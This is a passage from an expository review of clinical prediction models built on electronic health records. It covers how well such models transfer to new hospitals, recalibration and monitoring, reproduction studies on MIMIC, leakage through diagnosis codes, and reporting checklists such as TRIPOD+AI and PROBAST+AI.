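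Developers of EHR foundation models often claim that their models generalise well, by which they usually mean that the models are easy to adapt to a new hospital. They normally give the model some labelled patient records from that hospital before testing it, whereas external validation tests a finished model unchanged.

In 2024 Lin Lawrence Guo and colleagues tested a model pretrained at Stanford on records from a children's hospital in Toronto and from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. After further pretraining on local records, the model needed fewer than 1% of the labelled patients to match boosted trees trained on all of them. The same group had earlier found that a Stanford foundation model lost some accuracy in later years, but less than a regression on counts of codes.

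Sun and colleagues adapted EHR-FM to the six Stanford diagnoses using between one and 128 patients with each disease. They first had to convert the codes, using official translation tables where these existed. For the remaining codes in the Taiwanese records, they had a language model propose matches and kept those with medium or high confidence. Some local codes stayed untranslated. An ordinary regression would need the same conversion, but a clinician can check its inputs by hand because there are perhaps a few dozen, compared with 225,568 different codes in the combined dataset.

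They also found that, when data were limited, adding aligned records from another country improved the model more than repeating records from a single country. This is evidence that variety in the training data helps, but it doesn't show that the model would work unchanged in a third country.

Park and colleagues found that foundation models predicted cancer better at Columbia than in the All of Us programme. Columbia had about three times as many patients, but their records were a third as long. Because the two datasets differ so much, the gap in performance is weak evidence of how well the models transfer to new settings.

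None of these studies compared an unchanged foundation model with an unchanged regression at a series of new hospitals, with the inputs to both prepared equally carefully. That comparison would matter most to hospitals without enough patients or staff to adapt a model.

### Local validation, recalibration and monitoring

A hospital that installs a model has to match each input to its own records, run the model without showing clinicians its scores, and compare the scores with what happened to the patients. It should count only predictions that came early enough to be useful. It then chooses its own threshold because it can't copy another hospital's. In the four-site results, a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory.

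If the ranking is good but the risks are wrong, recalibration may be enough. The hospital fits two numbers, a and b, to its own patients:

corrected log odds = a + b × predicted log odds

A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. In Vanderbilt's later admissions, the regression for clots had a = 0.201 and b = 0.983. A patient with a predicted risk of 1.5% therefore had a corrected risk of about 2.0%. With a fixed threshold of 2%, the correction would add alerts for patients whose original predictions were between about 1.5% and 2%. If a model ranks patients poorly, as Epic's first sepsis model did, the hospital has to refit it or stop using it.

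Small hospitals have too few cases to do this well. One with 2,000 admissions a year and a clot rate of 1.4% would see 28 clots a year. If the model caught 69% of them, its true detection rate could be from about 52% to 86%. Vanderbilt had 864 clots in its test period, which narrows the margin to about three points either way. Several small hospitals could pool their results if they record the inputs in the same way.

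After a model is installed, staff can spot problems fastest by tracking the share of admissions it flags and how often each input is missing, because neither check requires outcome data. Vanderbilt's regression, for example, flagged 10.4% of admissions. If that share doubled within a week, the most likely cause would be a broken data feed or a changed code. Calibration and the share of correct alerts take longer to check because the hospital has to wait for enough cases.

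Visible alerts make even those checks hard to interpret. An alert that prevents a clot makes the model look worse, because the predicted outcome never happens. A sepsis alert can make the model look better, because the Sepsis-3 criteria count a patient as a case only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts both can therefore create the case the model predicted. Wong and colleagues checked that sepsis had not become more common after the switch, which is reassuring, but they note that the problem has no standard solution. One remedy is to withhold alerts for a random share of patients, which also lets the hospital keep testing whether the alerts help. Withholding them is easier to justify while their benefit is unknown.

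Validation falls mainly to hospitals, but only slightly more than half of those with predictive models reported in 2024 that they monitored all or most of them. For Epic's second sepsis model, the company set the design and the list of inputs, while Mass General Brigham's staff matched the inputs and trained the model on their own patients, which a large academic system can do. An editorial on the 2021 Michigan study argued that every health system should employ data scientists to validate models, as it employs clinicians to adapt national guidelines. It also warned that hospitals might be unable to validate complex models themselves, in which case developers would have to publish more or share their code.

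Regulators do little monitoring of clinical AI tools in use. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, the company founder Michael Craige points out that FDA's review was never designed to follow a product's performance after it reaches the market, and that the agency's work on detecting drift is still preliminary. Craige wrote before the withdrawal of the model cards was final, and he argued for keeping them partly because they made vendors publish a schedule for validating and updating each tool.

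## Reproduction studies and audits of what is reported

When a model performs poorly at a new hospital, researchers can check the original result by repeating the study. This requires the same records and a full account of how the first team processed them, but most studies built on health records do not make both available.

### Rebuilding 38 mortality experiments

MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, gives researchers a rare chance to repeat each other's work because anyone who completes its access procedure can use it. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) collected 28 published studies that used MIMIC to predict patients' deaths. The studies reported 38 experiments, which differed in the outcome, the patients included or the hours of data used. For each experiment, the team applied the paper's stated selection criteria to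 the database and counted the patients who met them.

In half of the experiments, the number of patients differed from the published number by at least 25%. The largest gap was for a paper that reported 10,202 patients but whose criteria produced 21,969. Death rates also differed. One study reported that 3.3% of its patients died within a year of leaving hospital, but the rate in the group rebuilt from its criteria was 29.8%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the study's researchers had excluded everyone who died in hospital and thought this too obvious to mention.

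Many papers did not state the minimum length of stay, the age limit or how they handled patients who returned to intensive care. "Excluded patients missing data" could describe many different rules, whereas another team can program "at least one heart rate observation". One of the closest matches in size between a reported patient group and its rebuilt version, 10,066 patients against 10,696, was for a study whose methods were described at length in a doctoral thesis. Yet the reported death rate was 17.0% and the rebuilt one 6.4%, so the two groups may still have contained different patients, or deaths may have been counted differently.

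Part of the mismatch arises because Johnson and colleagues rebuilt everything in the newer version of the database, which would tend to make their groups larger than those in the studies that had used an older, smaller version. But they also dropped two studies whose criteria they couldn't apply at all, so the sample leaves out some of the worst cases.

They also fitted two untuned models to each rebuilt group, using a simple set of vital signs and laboratory results. The boosted trees had a higher AUROC than the published model in 32 of the 38 experiments, and logistic regression did in 27. These results show that readers could learn little from comparing AUROCs across these papers, because a team could appear to beat its predecessors just by selecting patients whose deaths were easier to predict. The results don't prove that the published models were poor, since the patients differed. The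 two new models can be compared more fairly because they had the same patients and inputs. The trees had the higher AUROC every time, usually by about 0.02.

### How much data and code researchers share

McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, distinguish three kinds of reproducibility. A result is technically reproducible if the same code and data give the same numbers. It is statistically reproducible if it holds after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different random division of patients into training and test groups. Conceptual reproducibility is the hardest to achieve because the result must hold in a new setting that fits the original description, such as another hospital's intensive-care unit. External validation tests this for a particular model.

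The team read 511 conference papers from 2017 to 2019 and compared health research with other branches of machine learning.

| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used public data | 55% | over 90% | over 90% | 85% |
| Released their code | 21% | 39% | 48% | not stated |
| Reported how much results varied | 44% | 21% | 32% | 37% |
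| Used more than one dataset | 23% | 80% | 58% | not stated |

Health researchers did better than the others on reporting variation, perhaps because many of them have a background in medical statistics. Privacy explains much of the gap in public data, but not the gap in code, which contains no patient data. It also doesn't justify relying on a single dataset when public datasets from other hospitals existed.

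A larger and more recent count had similar results. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, used software to search 528 papers from three specialist conferences and 2,082 from the medical database PubMed, all from 2018 to 2024. They report that 74% of the papers relied on private data or shared no code. Papers on health records were the least likely of any topic to share code. About 60–70% of the conference papers used public data, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers, and fewer than one in five PubMed papers linked to any code.

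These figures come from a crude search for words such as "GitHub" and "MIMIC". When the team checked 30 papers by hand, half had used public data, although the search had found only a third. The 74% is therefore probably too high. But a link to code doesn't mean that the code runs or produces the published numbers, so the share of papers that an outsider could repeat is probably lower than the share that look open.

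Papers with both public data and code received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither. Wu and colleagues present this as an incentive for researchers to share their data and code. The difference may partly reflect which groups share, since well-known laboratories probably attract more citations anyway.

### Diagnosis codes from the end of the stay

Rerunning the original code can't reveal data leakage, because the rerun repeats it. Leakage gives a model information that nobody would have when using the model, and hospital diagnosis codes are a common source.

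Suppose a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis, she goes into septic shock, and several days later her heart stops and she dies. On the first day, her only diagnosis was abdominal pain. After her death, a coder enters all her diagnoses for billing, and the research database lists them under that admission without times. A model trained on that list can use the cardiac arrest to predict her death, even though the diagnosis was entered after she died.

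In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much diagnosis codes reveal about the outcome. They took 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death, and trained three models on the diagnosis codes alone, with no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. These scores are higher than those of published models that used far more of the record.

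The regression weights show why. Cardiac arrest had an odds ratio of about 220, brain death 113 and a palliative care visit 98. A doctor who read that list would see at once that the model was detecting deaths that had already happened or that staff expected. The importance rankings of the two tree models were nearly as revealing, with palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders close to the top. But few readers would suspect leakage from a scratched cornea, the 17th most important code in XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable, so the code signals a low risk of death.

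A review of 100 heavily cited prediction studies based on MIMIC found that 37 of the 92 that predicted an event during the admission (40%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against this. Some of the 37 results may still have value, because a code for diabetes, for example, usually describes something doctors knew on the first day. The damage depends on the outcome and on what else the model uses, but a reader can't tell from a high AUROC how much of that performance would remain in real use. Fan and colleagues, who benchmarked explanation methods, also gave their MIMIC-IV models diagnosis codes, and the models predicted death with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96. If the codes came from the admission in which the patient died, some of the explanations they tested described predictions based on leaked information.

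Codes are unreliable in other ways too. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) points out that a code may stand for a diagnosis that doctors considered before settling on another. Codes without times also leave the order of events unclear. *A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies* (2026) found many cases of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves, among patients who returned to intensive care after a valve replacement. The infection could be a complication of the operation or the reason for it.

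### Other routes for leakage

Information from the future can also enter a model through inputs other than codes. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts death from the first 48 hours in intensive care. An earlier version included each patient's total length of stay as an input, which nobody knows until the stay ends. Longer stays were associated with more deaths, so this input helped the network predict the outcome. The researchers found the error in an audit of their own work, removed the input and replaced all their results.

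A long observation window can have the same effect. Sainsbury and colleagues note that a record running to the end of a stay contains comfort care orders and the last laboratory results before death, so they cut the data off at 24 or 48 hours. In the experiments of Johnson and colleagues, plain logistic regression reached 0.977 for one study that used the entire stay, but scored between 0.85 and 0.89 in most of the experiments limited to the first 24 hours.

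Leakage also occurs when the same patient is in both the training and the test data. Splitting admissions at random causes this because many patients return to hospital, and a flexible model can then partly recognise a returning patient instead of learning what makes people ill. Johnson and colleagues prevented this by keeping all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split. Ramadan and colleagues removed from their test data anyone who also appeared in training.

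In 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published the best-known count of leakage across the sciences, reporting that researchers in 17 fields had found it in 294 papers. The count includes only errors already found and published, so it is a minimum and can't be turned into a rate. In their own case study, on predicting civil wars, complex models seemed to outperform logistic regression by a wide margin, but the advantage disappeared once the two researchers corrected the leakage. That fits the review of clinical comparisons in which machine learning outperformed regression only in the studies at high risk of bias.

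Ramadan and colleagues recommend that researchers fix the moment of prediction in advance and use only data that the record system had stored by then. The time of an event doesn't show when its data was stored, because staff often document events after they happen. The flag that marks a diagnosis as present on admission is also unsuitable, because coders add it after discharge along with the diagnosis code. Ramadan and colleagues also suggest that every paper briefly state when each kind of input becomes available.

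### Shared formats, public code and public benchmarks

Even without leakage, studies built on health records are hard to repeat because the data are usually private, papers typically describe only a few of the dozens of small decisions made in selecting patients, and much of the training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, can determine which patients are in the test group and what a neural network's initial weights are. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) lists seeds, data splits and software versions among the small differences that lead to divergent results on MIMIC. The effect is largest when few patients have the outcome, since moving a handful of them between groups can noticeably change the AUROC.

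A shared data format helps researchers reproduce studies that use private data. The OMOP common data model puts every hospital's records into the same tables and vocabularies, so a program written at one hospital can run at another, and the hospitals need to share only the results. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is a simpler format designed for machine learning, in which a record is a list of events, each with a patient, a time and a code. Neither format ensures that the same data mean the same thing at different hospitals. For example, two hospitals can store heart rate in the same column but differ in how often nurses measure it.

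Public code shows how patients were selected better than any description, because the code is the exact rule. Packages such as PyHealth and YAIB supply code for extracting patients and prediction tasks from public databases, and researchers can ship their software in a container that fixes every version. Wu and colleagues recommend these tools, though Wu and Sun have an interest in the matter because they work on PyHealth. They also expect AI agents to do some of the work of rerunning published studies, which would be most useful for papers with open data. Where data must stay private, McDermott and colleagues suggest releasing artificial patients with the code, so that outsiders can at least check that it runs.

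Public benchmarks such as EHRSHOT fix the patients, tasks and test group for everyone, so any mistake in a benchmark affects every study that uses it. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examined a released dataset that combines chest X-rays with health records and labels each image for eight conditions. Working back from the codes in MIMIC-IV, the researchers found a single rule that reproduces the labels of 10,477 of the 10,479 patients. The rule takes the diagnoses from the admission listed last in the file for each patient and applies them to all of that patient's X-rays. When the researchers instead used the admission in which each X-ray was taken, at least one label changed for 36.8% of the images.

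The rule also searches for words in code titles. It counts any "malignant neoplasm" as lung cancer, and only 14% of the patients marked as having lung cancer had a tumour that began in the lung. The code it most often counted as a fracture was for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture. A team that downloaded the dataset and reran a published model could match its AUROC to the third decimal place and still not be predicting lung cancer. Outsiders found the fault only because they had access to the underlying records, which they would not have with a private dataset.

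Heavy use of a few databases also risks what McDermott and colleagues call dataset-specific overfitting. If hundreds of teams tune their methods on MIMIC, some methods will look good because they suit one Boston hospital's data.

### The TRIPOD checklists

Most hospital data will stay private, so readers usually depend on what a paper reports. TRIPOD, first published in 2015, is the standard checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced the 2015 version with one that covers both regression and machine learning. They developed it through two rounds of surveys, with 170 and 200 participants, and a consensus meeting. It has 27 items, some with several parts, for a total of 52. The table paraphrases a few of them.

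| Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Inputs | How and when each one was measured |
| Missing data | How the researchers handled them, and why they left any data out |
| Model access | The full model as a formula, code or online interface, and any restrictions on its use |
| Data and code | Whether and where others can obtain the study data and the analysis code |
| Subgroups | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups such as those defined by sex or ethnicity |
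| Fairness | Any methods used to make the model fair, and the reasons for them |

The item on model access is stricter than the legally required model cards in the United States, which had no entry for a model's formula. It still doesn't favour readable models, because a company could comply by offering an online service that returns each patient's risk without disclosing the model's weights. The items on data and code are weaker, because authors can satisfy them by stating that neither is available. A regression has a practical advantage, since its authors can print the whole model in a small table.

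Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting, not quality. A paper could fully describe leaking inputs and still meet every item, though the item on when inputs were measured would at least give readers the information they need to notice the leak.

TRIPOD-LLM, which Jack Gallifant and colleagues published in January 2025, adapts the checklist to studies that use large language models. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, not all of which apply to every study. Under it, authors should report the exact model and version, how recent its training data are, the prompts, and the settings that control randomness. These details matter because a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. A hospital that used such a model to summarise patients' histories might be unable to repeat its study a year later, and would need the version and the prompt to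 work out why.

### From answers to a risk-of-bias rating

PROBAST, the companion tool for judging quality, is a set of questions that a reviewer answers about a study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates it for machine learning, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome, and analysis.

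The reviewer answers each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information or not applicable. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026), a review that used the tool, a single "no" or "probably no" put a domain at high risk. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that one high-risk domain makes the whole evaluation high-risk, and that a low overall rating requires a low rating in every domain.

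VTE-AI, the Vanderbilt regression model for blood clots, is one example. The table covers six issues, and another reviewer might assess some of them differently.

| Domain | Issue | What the published work shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Do the data suit the purpose? | 132,330 routine admissions to the hospital that will use the model | Yes |
| Predictors | Will every input be available when the model is used? | Coded illnesses include some that doctors first diagnosed during the stay | Probably no |
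| Outcome | Did the researchers identify the outcome reliably? | Billing codes, with 120 coded clots confirmed by hand but no count of missed ones | Probably yes |
| Analysis | Were there enough patients? | About five times the number that 82 candidate inputs require | Yes |
| Analysis | Did they handle missing data well? | They gave the median to everyone without a reading, including 48.5% of admissions for heart rate | Probably no |
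| Analysis | Did they test on patients not used for fitting? | They tested on admissions from later years | Yes |

Two domains contain a "probably no", so under the strict rule the evaluation is at high risk of bias, even though the model has published weights, a large sample and a test on later patients, which is more than most papers offer. The rating was possible because the developers disclosed the inputs, so a reviewer can see that low blood oxygen is among them and ask when doctors recorded it. If the developers had described the inputs only as "clinical data", the reviewer would have answered "no information".

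Aslam and colleagues' model for emergency admissions would do better on the timing of inputs. They used the same cutoff date for everyone, 1 April 2019, took inputs only from records before it and counted admissions in the following 12 months. A prediction made during a hospital stay has no such natural cutoff, which is one reason leakage is so common in hospital models.

The rating does not show how large a bias is. Filling in a missing heart rate with the median and using brain death to predict death both lead to a "high" rating. Under the strict rule, a single failed question is enough for that rating. The original PROBAST had 20 questions, and a study with an independent 10% chance of failing each one would have an 88% chance of failing at least one. Guidance for the original tool let reviewers judge whether a "no" mattered. Using that judgment can make a rating more informative, but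 it also leads to some disagreement between reviewers.

The tool also defines data leakage more narrowly than most of the literature on health records does. Its glossary applies the term to development data that end up in the evaluation, for example when the same patient is in both groups. Discharge codes would come under the question about the availability of inputs, so a reviewer who looked for them only under leakage could miss them.

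### How completely papers report

In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (2022), Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues applied the 2015 checklist to the same 152 machine-learning papers from 2018 and 2019 whose methods they examined elsewhere. The median paper reported 38.7% of the items. Nearly all (98%) described the source of their data, but only 5.9% fully reported the model's performance. Only 5.2% specified the model fully enough to meet the checklist, so others could not test most of these models, whatever their type.

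Two reviews from 2026 used the newer checklist. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* covers 53 studies that predicted how Covid patients would fare, and *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* covers 30 studies of treatment for oesophageal cancer.

| Papers | Checklist | Typical share of items reported |
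|---|---|---|
| 152 machine-learning papers, all fields | TRIPOD 2015 | 39% |
| 31 Covid studies using conventional statistics | TRIPOD 2015 | 38% |
| 22 Covid studies using machine learning | TRIPOD+AI | 28% |
| 30 oesophageal cancer studies using machine learning | TRIPOD+AI | 65% |

The Covid review concludes that machine-learning studies report less completely than conventional ones, by a statistically significant ten points, but the reviewers scored the two groups with different checklists. The newer checklist includes items on fairness, protocols and code sharing that research teams early in the pandemic had no reason to expect. The machine-learning papers in the first row and the conventional Covid studies in the second score almost the same on the 2015 checklist, so using regression does not seem to make researchers report more thoroughly.

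The cancer studies did much better overall, and 93% of them clearly defined their inputs. But fewer reported the items an outsider would need most: 47% explained how to calculate a prediction, 40% shared their full data and 23% provided the code. A total score can hide this, since a paper earns as much credit for stating its objectives as for releasing the model.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 gave an AUROC or C statistic, but only 38 reported calibration, and three tested a model prospectively. The review rated reporting as good in 41 studies, although many of them left out details another team would need to rebuild the data processing. Someone choosing a model for a ward could usually learn from these studies how well it ranks patients, but about half the time would find nothing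 on whether its predicted risks are accurate.

The share of studies at high risk of bias is larger than the share with poor reporting. Andaur Navarro and colleagues assessed 171 analyses in the 152 machine-learning papers (152 newly developed models and 19 external validations) and rated 148 (87%) at high risk. The strict rating rule explains only part of this. In 56% of models, too few patients had the outcome, while 41% handled missing data inadequately and 39% did not check properly for overfitting. All three faults tend to make flexible methods look better in reported results while making them perform worse in practice.

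### One vendor's documents

Hospitals buy most of their models from the company that supplies their record system, so the vendor's documents matter more to them than journal articles. In 2022 Jonathan Lu and colleagues at Stanford University compared the documents for 12 of Epic's models with 15 published reporting guidelines. The guidelines contained 220 different items, 77 of which appeared in only one of them. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied to it.

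All the documents defined the outcome and gave an AUROC. Half or fewer reported external validation, the uncertainty of the results or the handling of missing data, and they often omitted results by race or sex. A hospital could therefore learn that a model had an AUROC of 0.8 but not whether anyone had found the same elsewhere, which proved to be the important information for Epic's first sepsis model.

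The 39% score is partly a result of combining 15 reporting guidelines, and no vendor could reasonably meet all 220 items. Still, the gaps are in the areas where a company has the least incentive to be open. Lu and colleagues examined documents that predate the legally required model cards, so repeating their audit on the 2025 cards would show how much the legal requirement changed reporting.

### Whether reporting has improved since 2024

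There is little sign of improvement so far. The difference between the 39% from 2018 and 2019 and the 65% in the cancer review is weak evidence of progress, because the two reviews used different checklists, covered different diseases and had different scorers. Reviews published in 2026 also include many papers written before TRIPOD+AI existed.

*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes how Singh and colleagues checked the abstracts of prediction papers on joint replacement surgery from two 18-month periods against four of the TRIPOD+AI criteria. No abstract met all four in either period. Fewer than one in five gave confidence intervals, with no increase between the periods, and a smaller share stated the number of participants in the second period. Abstracts are short, so the full papers may have reported more, but confidence intervals take up only a few characters.

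Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models*, describe insufficient reporting as a persistent barrier to using prediction models, particularly those labelled machine learning or AI. The team, which includes Moons, a co-author of both checklists, proposes five questions for a quick first appraisal of a manuscript. This suggests they don't expect journal reviewers to work through 52 subitems each time.

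Requiring authors to share code seems to work better than recommending it. Wu and colleagues found that conferences with a rule on sharing code had substantially more papers with links to code, while the rate in PubMed journals, which mostly have no such rule, hardly changed between 2018 and 2024. The conferences also differ in other ways, including having readers who are programmers and expect to see code. A journal could easily test the idea by making code a condition of publication for prediction models, with an exception for authors who can show that a contract forbids sharing it.
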